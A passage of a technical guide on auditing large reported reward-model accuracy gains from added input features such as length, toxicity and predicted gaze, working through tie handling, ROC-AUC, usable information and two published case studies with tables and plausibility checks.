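# How to audit large reported gains in reward model accuracy from added input features

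## What reward model accuracy measures and what an extra input can add

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to score text instead of writing it. It takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, which it is trained to make higher for responses people prefer. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. They also use reward models to pick the best of several answers. In both uses the reward model's errors affect the finished product, so researchers want to know how often its scores agree with human judgment.

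Researchers usually report a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of response pairs in a test set where the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Guessing gives 50%, and disagreement among annotators keeps even a perfect model well short of 100% on many datasets. Some papers report that accuracy rises by 5 to 20 percentage points when the reward model receives an added feature, meaning any input besides the text of the prompt and response, such as the response's length, a toxicity score, predicted eye movements, a written critique, or a profile of the user. Gains that large would be valuable, but a contaminated test set or a badly trained comparison model would also produce gains of about this size. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing exactly what accuracy measures and what an extra input could contribute in principle.

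### From preferences to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels come from human annotators or from a prompted language model. Nobody tells the reward model what score a response deserves. To get from comparisons to scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for rating competitors from the results of their matches. If the chosen response has score $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is

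$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ over all pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss and describes the usual architecture, in which a small linear layer turns the language model's internal state at the last token of the response into the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still treats this as standard.

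Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A explains how to soak the stain, response B recommends buying a new shirt, and the annotator picks A. The reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31, the loss would be 1.17, and the gradient on the scores would be more than twice as large. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

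Adding 100 to both scores does not change the predicted preference, because the formula uses only the difference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that any shift that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Training therefore does not fix how scores on the wine question compare with scores on a question about tax law, so a response that scores 1.2 on the first may be better or worse than one that scores 1.2 on the second.

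Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about annotators that is sufficient for the formula: every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Real annotators may well violate these assumptions. Sun and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because choosing the best response requires only the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true utility preserves that order. This is a fair defence of judging reward models by accuracy, which depends only on order.

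### Which pairs count as correct

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure for its benchmark, RewardBench. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 count the same as 0.41 and 0.40. An added feature that corrects the order of a few hundred nearly tied pairs can therefore raise accuracy visibly while barely changing the loss, so an auditor should ask for both numbers. The accuracy expected from guessing also depends on the test format. The successor benchmark, presented in *RewardBench 2* (2025), mostly asks for the one correct response among four, so guessing would score 25%.

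Ties can affect measured accuracy by more than the gain under audit. A reward model with a continuous output almost never gives two responses the same score, but a model that writes out a rating on a short scale often does. *IRPM* (2026) reports an average tie rate of 8.2% for one such model, which falls to 0.47% when the score is averaged over eight samples. In machine translation, *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that a quality metric with decimal outputs tied on 0.7% of English-German pairs, while GPT-4, prompted for a rating, tied on 69.6%.

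An evaluator can mark ties wrong, drop them, or give them half credit. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reward models for generated video and marked ties wrong. LiFT tied on 61% of pairs and scored 19.5%, far below chance. With half credit for ties, it scores 50%, the same as guessing. VisionReward tied on 21% of pairs and came seventh with 58.0%. Its accuracy rises to 68.5% with half credit, or to about 73% if the ties are dropped, which is roughly level with the winner.

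Tied scores should get half credit wherever annotators had to pick a side, because that equals the expected accuracy if a coin flip broke each tie. Dropping ties rewards a model for giving tied scores on hard cases. Deutsch and colleagues showed a similar effect with a translation metric. When they rounded its scores into a few coarse buckets, the difficult groups of translations became all ties and fell out of the average, and the metric's correlation with human ratings jumped. Where annotators could declare a tie, Deutsch and colleagues recommend crediting the scorer for predicting it.

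An added feature can raise accuracy just by breaking ties. The text-only baseline is the same reward model, trained and tuned in the same way, without the added feature. If it ties on 20% of pairs and ties count as wrong, those ties can be broken by appending any finely graded number, even random noise, with a weight too small to change how the other pairs are ranked. With random noise, about half of the ties break the right way, so accuracy rises by about 10 points with no information added.

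### Why ROC-AUC can move when accuracy does not

Some papers report ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, alongside or instead of pairwise accuracy. When computed on single responses, ROC-AUC is the probability that a chosen response drawn at random from the whole test set scores higher than a rejected response drawn the same way, with ties counting as half. The two metrics are easy to confuse because guessing gives 0.5 on both, but the responses compared in ROC-AUC nearly always belong to different prompts.

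In a hypothetical test set with two prompts, the chosen and rejected responses score 5 and 4 on a tax question, and 1 and 0 on a wine question. Pairwise accuracy is 100%. ROC-AUC compares every chosen response with every rejected one, including across prompts, and is only 0.75 because one of the four comparisons is wrong (the chosen wine answer scores 1 and the rejected tax answer scores 4). If an added feature reveals the topic, the model can subtract 4 from every tax score. This raises ROC-AUC to 1.0 without changing which response scores higher on either prompt.

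Pooling can also distort ROC-AUC in the other direction. Sun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how quality varies, two responses to different prompts differ in true quality by at least as much on average as two responses to the same prompt. The pooled comparison may therefore be easier for a model whose scores are comparable across prompts. Another version of ROC-AUC avoids the problem by shuffling the order within each pair and computing the area on score differences, which cancels the prompt-level shifts. An auditor has to find out which version a paper used before comparing its ROC-AUC with any accuracy figure.

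### Where added features come from

A program or a trained classifier can compute text-derived features, such as length, toxicity scores and predicted gaze, from the same prompt and response that the reward model already reads. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) uses response length, a toxicity score, an indicator of refusal and a measure of similarity between prompt and response. Its reward is the ordinary text score, plus a weighted sum of these features, plus a term for interactions between features and text. Predicted gaze is text-derived because a network estimates how a reader's eyes would move over the response, without any reader taking part.

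Other features are measured from people, such as gaze, response time and a user's past choices. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 participants chose between two AI-generated images over 1,800 trials while a tracker followed their eyes. A simple classifier given only summary measures of gaze, and not the images, predicted the choice with 67.6% accuracy (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 74.0%). Adding where the participant looked last raised accuracy to 75.1%, and that last fixation alone gave 76%. But by the moment of the key press, participants were looking at the image they were about to choose about 80% of the time, so the last fixation is close to a record of the decision. It can predict labels in a finished experiment, but it isn't available for a response that no one has seen yet.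 A user's history exists before the choice, so a deployed system could use it.

Other models can also write the input, as critiques, reference answers or verdicts on a rubric. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) starts from a scheme in which each response gets a verdict on every criterion in a list, each criterion carries points, and the reward is the share of points earned. Two responses with the same total tie even if their verdicts differ, which is one way coarse scores enter a comparison. How much a model-written input can add depends on what information the model had access to. If a critic model sees only the prompt and the response, its critique is also text-derived, however long it is. If it can search the web or consult an expert's solution, its critique may contain facts that are not in the text.

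### What a function of the text can and cannot add

Let $X$ be the text of a preference pair, $Y$ the label that records which response the annotator chose, and $\varphi(X)$ a text-derived feature. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ on average. The data-processing inequality holds that computation cannot increase it:

$$I(\varphi(X);Y) \le I(X;Y), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad I(X,\varphi(X);Y) = I(X;Y).$$

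The equality on the right is what matters to an auditor. The word count can be computed from the text, so adding it as an input changes no probability, and the best possible predictor with text and length is exactly as accurate as the best possible predictor with text alone. Adding a randomly sampled critique doesn't change this, because the randomness is unrelated to the label. The one practical exception is that pipelines often cut long inputs at a fixed number of tokens, in which case the length of the full response gives new information to a reward model that sees only the beginning.

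If that were the whole story, every gain from a text-derived feature would be spurious. It is not, because the inequality concerns predictors with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the gap with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt the one into the other, yet a real reader learns the plans only from the plain text. Xu and colleagues define a quantity that respects this difference. Fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, for instance all reward models of a given architecture. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family achieves, and the usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the drop in that loss from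 having $X$ at all:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_0-H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X).$$

Here $H_0$ is the lowest expected log loss that the family $\mathcal V$ achieves without any input. Usable information equals ordinary mutual information when $\mathcal V$ is unrestricted. For a realistic $\mathcal V$, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

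The definition applies directly to the Bradley-Terry loss, which is a log loss. If the chosen response comes first half the time, the uncertainty about which response was chosen is 1 bit without any input. A reward model with an average test loss of 0.60 in natural-log units, or 0.87 bits, has therefore extracted about 0.13 bits from the text. The value of an added feature is the further drop in uncertainty when the model gets the feature along with the text, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X,\varphi(X))$. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this conditional measure in *Conditional probing* to study the internals of language models. They train one predictor on the baseline input joined to the feature and another on the baseline input joined to a constant of the same size, then subtract the first predictor's loss from the second's.

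Published measurements allow a rough estimate of what adding length as an input can contribute. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model T5-base on SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit votes. The text of the pair gave 0.117 bits of information about the label. The difference in length alone gave 0.066 bits, and adding the text to that gave another 0.069. Text and length together therefore gave 0.135 bits, 0.018 more than the text alone, even though the length can be computed from the text. For a well-calibrated model that is equally confident about every pair, that increase would correspond to about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the 0.018 is a difference between separately trained models and Zhang and colleagues treat anything under 0.01 bits as indistinguishable from zero. Still, the measured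 gain is small, and the theory permits it to be positive.

A text-derived feature can help a limited learner in two ways. First, it can make a pattern easier to learn. A transformer has to learn from noisy labels how to compare the lengths of two responses, and a length input supplies those lengths directly. Second, it can add knowledge from other data. A toxicity classifier was trained on many labelled examples of abuse that the reward model never saw, and its score condenses what it learned into one number. $\mathcal V$-information captures this help only in part, because it refers to the best predictor in the family and, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, ignores how many examples it takes to find that predictor. A large reward model can surely represent word counts, so if a length input helps it, the more likely reason is that the model had not yet learned the pattern. More preference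 data should then shrink the advantage.

### Six explanations for a gain

When a paper reports that an added feature raised accuracy, any of the following could be behind it.

- Real signal. The feature carries information about the preference that the text lacks, and it will be available in use. Text-derived features cannot do this when the reward model reads the full text; a user's earlier choices can.
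- Easier learning. The information was in the text and the feature made it usable. This is a real benefit to whoever trains that model on that amount of data, and a much weaker claim than the discovery of a new signal.
- Leakage. Information about test labels or test items reaches the model and would be absent in real use. A last fixation recorded just before the key press is one example, and a critique by a model that knew which response had won is another. Shared material is a quieter route: Li and colleagues kept all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the training-test split because several pairs can reuse the same video.
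- Artifact. A regularity in how someone built the dataset predicts the label without reflecting quality. On GenAI-Bench, a benchmark for judges of generated video, Li and colleagues could predict 74.1% of the labels from the names of the two video generators, without looking at a single frame. A feature that gives away the source of a response would shine on such a test.
- Weak baseline. The text-only model had less tuning, fewer trainable parameters or coarser scores than the model with the feature, and the gain measures that handicap.
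- Chance. The test set is small, or the reported run is the luckiest of several.

A reported gain can come from several of these sources at once. For example, a ten-point gain might include six points from breaking ties, three from easier learning and one from luck. You can't determine how much each contributed from a single comparison of two accuracy figures.

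## Two published gains used as test cases

Oprea and Bâra gave ten reward models four extra numbers about each response and reported gains of 7 to 11 points in pairwise accuracy. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) gave three reward models predictions of how a reader's eyes would move over the text. Their system, GazeReward, gained 1 to 9 points on two test sets and up to 19 on a third. Both experiments derived the added features from text.

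### Case A: four features on HH-RLHF

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators compared two replies at the end of a conversation and marked the one they preferred. Oprea and Bâra used its 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. In some pairs, either choice is hard to defend. In one, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The chosen reply suggests tricking someone gullible into handing over a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling a locker with dog excrement.

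The ten models range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Five were already reward models. The others include a small chat model, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and two embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search. Oprea and Bâra trained each model with and without the features. They used the Bradley-Terry loss and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

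The four features are response length, toxicity, refusal and prompt-response similarity. In their analysis of the dataset, Oprea and Bâra measured toxicity with the open-source classifier Detoxify and similarity with a small embedding model. Their definitions don't specify whether length is counted in tokens or characters, or whether the refusal indicator is a yes-or-no value or a probability, so anyone rebuilding the experiment would have to guess.

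The ordinary text score is a weighted sum of the entries in the text vector, a list of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and response. The reward model adds two terms to this score. The first is a weighted sum of the four features. The second, an interaction term, is a weighted sum of the products of features and text vector entries, which lets the effect of a feature depend on the text. For example, greater length could raise the score of a recipe and lower the score of a refusal. The size of the weight matrix implies that the model multiplies every feature by every entry, so a text vector with 1,024 entries would need 4,096 interaction weights.

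| Model | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, with features | Gain (points) | ROC-AUC, text only | ROC-AUC, with features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large reward model | 0.72 | 0.83 | 11 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Starling-RM 7B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia 6.9B | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, sentence inference | 0.68 | 0.76 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| E5-large | 0.67 | 0.75 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
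| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.66 | 0.74 | 8 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 large, helpful | 0.64 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| BGE-large | 0.63 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 large, harmless | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.60 | 0.68 | 8 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Every model improves, and the one with the best text-only score improves the most. Oprea and Bâra report that model's ROC-AUC gain as 14%, which is a relative change equal to 10 points. They also report accuracy gains of 7–11%, but those figures are percentage points.

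Oprea and Bâra describe ROC-AUC as treating each pair as a binary classification. If the chosen response always came first, every correct label would be the same and ROC-AUC would be undefined, so they must have shuffled the pairs or pooled single responses, but they do not say which. They also report F1, which combines precision and recall. It is exactly 0.02 below ROC-AUC for all ten models, both with and without the features. The gap would normally vary, because the two metrics depend on the scores in different ways. Oprea and Bâra do not comment on this pattern, and an auditor would want to recompute all the metrics from the raw scores.

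To find out which features mattered, Oprea and Bâra added them to the best model one at a time.

| Input | Pairwise accuracy | Gain (points) | ROC-AUC | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.72 | | 0.74 | |
| Text and length | 0.75 | 3 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.78 | 6 | 0.80 | 6 |
| Text and refusal | 0.74 | 2 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Text and similarity | 0.77 | 5 | 0.79 | 5 |
| Text and all four | 0.83 | 11 | 0.84 | 10 |

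These gains are surprising because the features hardly differ between chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. About 72–73% of responses in both groups count as refusals, and similarity has almost the same distribution in both. Toxicity is close to zero for most responses in both groups, although the rejected ones include more extreme values. Oprea and Bâra explain the gains by interactions between features, arguing that a feature that barely predicts the label by itself can help a model when combined with other features and the text, especially on subtle cases.

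The results from adding one feature at a time only partly fit this explanation. The four separate accuracy gains add up to 16 points, while the joint gain is 11, so the features seem to overlap more than they reinforce each other. However, gains also get harder as accuracy approaches the limit set by annotator disagreement. Interactions between a feature and the text could still matter, since even the single-feature models can use them, but Oprea and Bâra report no run without the interaction term. They also applied SHAP and LIME, two methods that attribute a model's output to parts of its input, but they report values for words such as "mindfulness" and "gullible", which don't show how much the four features contributed.

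### Case B: predicted gaze in GazeReward

When people read, they look longer at some words than at others, and eye-tracking researchers use these differences to study attention and comprehension. Recording gaze for thousands of chatbot responses would be expensive, so Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used two existing networks that predict gaze from text.

The smaller network has 17.5 million parameters and predicts the total reading time of each token. The larger one has 125 million and predicts five measures: total reading time, the duration of the first fixation, the time before the reader moves on to the right, the number of fixations, and the share of readers who fixate on the word. Both learned from recordings of people reading English, with 12 to 84 readers per corpus. Both stay frozen while the reward model trains.

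A small trainable network then converts the predictions for each token into a vector the same size as a token embedding, which is the vector that represents a token at the reward model's input. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two ways of using these gaze vectors. GazeConcat puts the gaze vectors before the text, between two special markers. GazeAdd adds each gaze vector to the embedding of the matching token. Because the gaze networks and the reward models split words into tokens differently, GazeAdd requires a step that reassigns the predictions word by word. This step did not work for Mistral 7B, so there are no GazeAdd results for that model.

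The other two base models are Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version, which Meta had already tuned on human preferences. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained each base model separately on two datasets. OASST1 consists of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and the chosen and rejected responses are the two most distinct replies to a prompt. HelpSteer2 contains rated responses, and the response in each pair with the higher helpfulness rating counts as chosen. OASST1 supplied 6,567 pairs for training, 1,160 for validation and 416 for testing, and HelpSteer2 supplied 5,938, 1,049 and 364. The test sets are small, so one pair changes accuracy by 0.24 percentage points on OASST1 and 0.27 on HelpSteer2. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also tested the OASST1-trained models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 items.

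The table gives accuracy in percent. The brackets give the gain over the text-only baseline in percentage points, then the relative gain that the paper reports. "Reading time" is the smaller network's prediction. "Five measures" and "two measures" come from the larger network, and the two measures are total reading time and first fixation. The figures after ± are the spread over three training runs.

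| Base model and input | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, text only | 65.9 ± 0.5 | 54.7 ± 0.7 | 46.9 |
| GazeConcat, reading time | 69.0 ± 0.4 (+3.1; 4.7%) | 61.1 ± 1.2 (+6.4; 11.8%) | 57.8 (+10.9; 23.1%) |
| GazeConcat, five measures | 70.2 ± 0.3 (+4.3; 6.6%) | 58.5 ± 1.6 (+3.8; 7.0%) | 58.4 (+11.5; 24.4%) |
| GazeConcat, two measures | 70.0 ± 0.4 (+4.1; 6.3%) | 60.6 ± 3.3 (+5.9; 10.9%) | 58.1 (+11.2; 23.8%) |
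| GazeAdd, reading time | 68.9 ± 0.9 (+3.0; 4.6%) | 62.3 ± 0.6 (+7.6; 13.9%) | 56.5 (+9.6; 20.3%) |
| GazeAdd, five measures | 70.2 ± 0.1 (+4.3; 6.6%) | 59.6 ± 1.1 (+4.9; 9.0%) | 54.9 (+8.0; 16.9%) |
| GazeAdd, two measures | 69.0 ± 0.4 (+3.1; 4.7%) | 60.3 ± 0.5 (+5.6; 10.2%) | 55.4 (+8.5; 17.9%) |
| Llama 3 8B, text only | 65.5 ± 2.1 | 53.3 ± 0.8 | 50.9 |
| GazeConcat, reading time | 69.3 ± 0.6 (+3.8; 5.9%) | 59.1 ± 0.2 (+5.8; 10.8%) | 58.4 (+7.5; 14.5%) |
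| GazeConcat, five measures | 71.5 ± 0.5 (+6.0; 9.2%) | 60.3 ± 0.5 (+7.0; 13.2%) | 58.1 (+7.2; 14.1%) |
| GazeConcat, two measures | 71.2 ± 0.8 (+5.7; 8.8%) | 57.9 ± 2.0 (+4.6; 8.6%) | 58.5 (+7.6; 14.8%) |
| GazeAdd, reading time | 68.9 ± 1.0 (+3.4; 5.3%) | 62.4 ± 1.0 (+9.1; 17.0%) | 56.6 (+5.7; 11.2%) |
| GazeAdd, five measures | 69.5 ± 0.3 (+4.0; 6.1%) | 58.6 ± 1.2 (+5.3; 10.0%) | 53.8 (+2.9; 5.6%) |
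| GazeAdd, two measures | 68.3 ± 0.7 (+2.8; 4.4%) | 59.3 ± 0.1 (+6.0; 11.3%) | 52.5 (+1.6; 3.1%) |
| Mistral 7B, text only | 66.3 ± 0.1 | 54.1 ± 0.3 | 41.2 |
| GazeConcat, reading time | 67.6 ± 1.7 (+1.3; 2.1%) | 57.6 ± 2.3 (+3.5; 6.5%) | 59.9 (+18.7; 45.4%) |
| GazeConcat, five measures | 70.2 ± 0.4 (+3.9; 5.9%) | 58.7 ± 2.4 (+4.6; 8.5%) | 60.3 (+19.1; 46.4%) |
| GazeConcat, two measures | 71.0 ± 1.0 (+4.7; 7.1%) | 56.0 ± 2.4 (+1.9; 3.4%) | 60.5 (+19.3; 46.9%) |

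Relative gains look largest where the baseline is weakest. Mistral's 46.9% relative gain on RewardBench is a rise of 19.3 points from a text-only accuracy of 41.2%, which is below chance.

The experiment has several good controls. The models with and without gaze start from the same checkpoint and train on the same data. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tuned the batch size, learning rate and learning-rate schedule for both the text-only baseline and GazeConcat, then reused the settings for GazeAdd. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and evaluated it on the datasets' original test splits. They trained with three random seeds, marked 15 of the 30 gains on OASST1 and HelpSteer2 as statistically significant, and released their code. They acknowledge that the gaze models have slightly more parameters than the baseline.

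The results changed considerably before publication. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues posted the first version in October 2024 and revised it twice in March 2025, before it appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The first version reports no spread over seeds. It shows Llama 3 8B scoring 58.6% on OASST1 without gaze and 73.1% with GazeConcat and two measures, a gain of 14.5 points. The published gain for the same configuration is 5.7 points. The gaze model's accuracy fell by 1.9 points between versions while the baseline's rose by 6.9, so most of the drop in the gain came from the better baseline. Some gaze results improved. GazeAdd with five measures rose from 51.9% and 54.3% on the two Llama models, well below the text-only baselines, to about 70% on both.

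The RewardBench figures, however, are identical in both versions, even though they come from models trained on OASST1 and those models' accuracy on OASST1 changed. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues most likely kept the evaluation of their original models. If so, the largest gains in the paper are measured against the older baselines and were not checked with repeated training.

### Later experiments with predicted gaze

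In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) trained chatbots against a gaze-informed reward model. For the reward model, they retrained the Mistral version of GazeReward, using GazeConcat with all five measures. With PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, a LLaMA chatbot converged in 28 steps with gaze and 41 without, and a Mistral chatbot in 29 and 53. Final quality barely differed. On a separate reward model, the LLaMA chatbot scored 1.19 with gaze and 1.09 without, and the Mistral chatbot 1.10 and 1.21. The spreads over three seeds ranged from 0.08 to 0.31.

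Galliamov and colleagues do not report pairwise accuracy for their gaze model or its text-only counterpart, so their study does not replicate GazeReward's gain. The faster convergence is weak evidence of better accuracy, because they got a similar speed-up without giving the reward model any gaze input. In that variant, they split an ordinary reward among the response's tokens in proportion to a function of predicted reading time, and training converged in 22 and 31 steps.

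Galliamov and colleagues' separate reward model is useful for auditing Case A because it is the same DeBERTa model that did best there. They report that it scores 69.25% accuracy on the HH-RLHF validation split. This makes Oprea and Bâra's text-only figure of 72% after further training believable, but the 83% still needs explaining.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, changed the form of GazeReward's gaze input. Readers of English take in letters around the point they are looking at, about 3–4 to the left and 14–15 to the right. Lee and colleagues therefore spread the predicted reading time of each token over its neighbours. The weight that token $i$ receives from token $j$ follows a bell curve:

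$$w_{j\to i}=\exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The width $\sigma$ has one value to the left of token $j$ and another to the right, and the reward model learns both during training. The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1, which preserves the total reading time. For Llama 3 8B with GazeConcat, the learned widths on OASST1 averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With those widths, the token immediately to the right gets 96% of the fixated token's weight, and the token immediately to the left gets 46%.

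Lee and colleagues used only total reading time from the smaller gaze network and trained every configuration with six seeds.

| Dataset, model and method | GazeReward input (%) | Spread-out gaze (%) | Gain in points (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeConcat | 68.38 ± 3.88 | 74.73 ± 1.55 | 6.35 (9.29%) |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 69.23 ± 4.92 | 74.81 ± 1.32 | 5.58 (8.06%) |
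| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct, GazeAdd | 70.30 ± 1.25 | 71.89 ± 1.22 | 1.59 (2.26%) |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B, GazeAdd | 69.27 ± 0.81 | 71.17 ± 1.21 | 1.90 (2.74%) |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 59.48 ± 3.66 | 62.64 ± 1.68 | 3.16 (5.31%) |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B, GazeConcat | 65.65 ± 2.12 | 74.20 ± 0.46 | 8.55 (13.02%) |

The baseline in every row includes predicted gaze. There is no text-only arm in the main experiments, the ablation of five ways to place the gaze values, or the appendix. The appendix compares the learned widths with OB1-reader, a cognitive model of reading. Their similarity is evidence that the learned spread resembles human attention, but not that gaze helps predict preferences. The experiments support the claim that spread-out gaze works better than gaze on single tokens, but either could still be no better than text alone.

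The follow-up gives some support to half of Case B, the gaze model's accuracy. For Llama 3 8B with GazeConcat and total reading time, Lee and colleagues measured 69.2% on OASST1 and 59.5% on HelpSteer2 with the original gaze input, compared with 69.3% and 59.1% for Lopez-Cardona and colleagues. The gaze model's average accuracy therefore seems reproducible, but none of these later studies measured the text-only accuracy that the gain depends on. Subtracting GazeReward's text-only 65.5% from the new 74.8% would give a gain of about 9 points on OASST1, but the data differ. Lee and colleagues dropped examples longer than 5,000 characters, which left 7,854 pairs, compared with 8,143 in the original experiment.

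### What the papers report and omit

A placebo feature, such as random or shuffled values, has the same shape as the added feature but carries none of its information. None of the four papers tests one, and none gives a confidence interval for its gain.

| | Oprea and Bâra | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Galliamov and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy with the feature | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
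| Text-only arm | Yes | Yes | For chatbot training only | No |
| Size of the accuracy test set | 8,550 pairs | 416 and 364 pairs; 2,985 items on RewardBench | No accuracy test of the gaze model | Only total dataset sizes |
| Random seeds | No number given | 3; no number given for RewardBench | 3 | 6 |
| Spread over seeds | No | Yes, except on RewardBench | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence interval | No | No | No | No |
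| Placebo feature | No | No | No | No |
| Link to the authors' code | No | Yes | Yes | No |

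## Checking whether the size of the gain is plausible

An auditor needs only the paper and some arithmetic to check whether the size of a gain is plausible. The published figures may show that the gain is smaller than it looks, that a very bad baseline explains part of it, or that the final accuracy is higher than the labels should allow.

### Converting relative gains to points

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report a 46.9% gain for Mistral on RewardBench. This is relative to a text-only accuracy of 41.2%, so it amounts to 19.3 percentage points. The same relative gain over a baseline of 72% would add 34 points, bringing accuracy to an impossible 106%. An auditor should therefore convert every gain to points before comparing papers.

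Gains stated in introductions and conclusions need the same conversion. The introduction to the GazeReward paper claims accuracy gains of over 10%, but no gain on OASST1 or HelpSteer2 exceeds 9.1 percentage points, and the largest relative gain on OASST1 is 9.2%. Oprea and Bâra conclude that accuracy and ROC-AUC rose by 7% to 14%, a range that mixes points and relative change.

### Comparing the baseline with guessing

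A model that guessed on RewardBench's 2,985 items would nearly always score within 2 points of 50%, so bad luck can't explain Mistral's 41.2%. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues attribute their weak baselines to small base models and little training data. Those causes would explain a score near 50%, but a model that scores 41.2% must be consistently ranking many pairs the wrong way round or producing many ties.

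If there are no ties, reversing all the text-only model's verdicts would give 58.8% accuracy. The best gaze model is only 1.7 points better, so up to 17.6 points of the 19.3-point gain could come from correcting an inverted baseline.

| Base model | Text only (%) | Text only, reversed (%) | Best with gaze (%) | Reported gain (points) | Gain over the better direction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
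| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.9 | 49.1 | 58.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 41.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 19.3 | 1.7 |

The model with the largest reported gain has the smallest gain once the direction of the predictions is ignored. The reversed score measures how much information the text-only scores already contain about the test labels, although the reversed model couldn't be used in practice because the decision to reverse it depends on those labels. Getting the direction right has practical value, but many changes to training could achieve it. Even adding random noise could move a below-chance accuracy towards 50%, which for Mistral would be a gain of up to 8.8 points.

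Training a model on one kind of preference can invert its ranking on another. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), which introduced the HH-RLHF data, found that models trained mainly to judge helpfulness scored much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa. RewardBench mixes chat, reasoning and safety items, so something similar may have happened to the models trained on OASST1, and accuracy by category would show whether it did.

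Ties are the other possible cause. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher, so a model that tied on 17.6% of pairs and performed at chance on the rest would score 41.2%. Ties on that scale are possible if the scores have low precision. For example, bfloat16, a number format common in machine learning, represents values between 4 and 8 only in steps of about 0.03. Checking the raw scores would show whether ties are the cause.

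The HelpSteer2 baselines, at 53.3% to 54.7%, are barely better than guessing. A gain of up to 9.1 points over these baselines shows that the gaze model learned something, but it doesn't show that gaze improves a reward model that already works. On OASST1, where the baselines reach about 66%, the gains are 1.3 to 6.0 points.

### Deriving the agreement ceiling

The agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor can reach from the text. People disagree about which response is better, and in many datasets each test label records only one person's choice. Even a predictor that always picks the majority's favourite is wrong whenever the labeller was in the minority.

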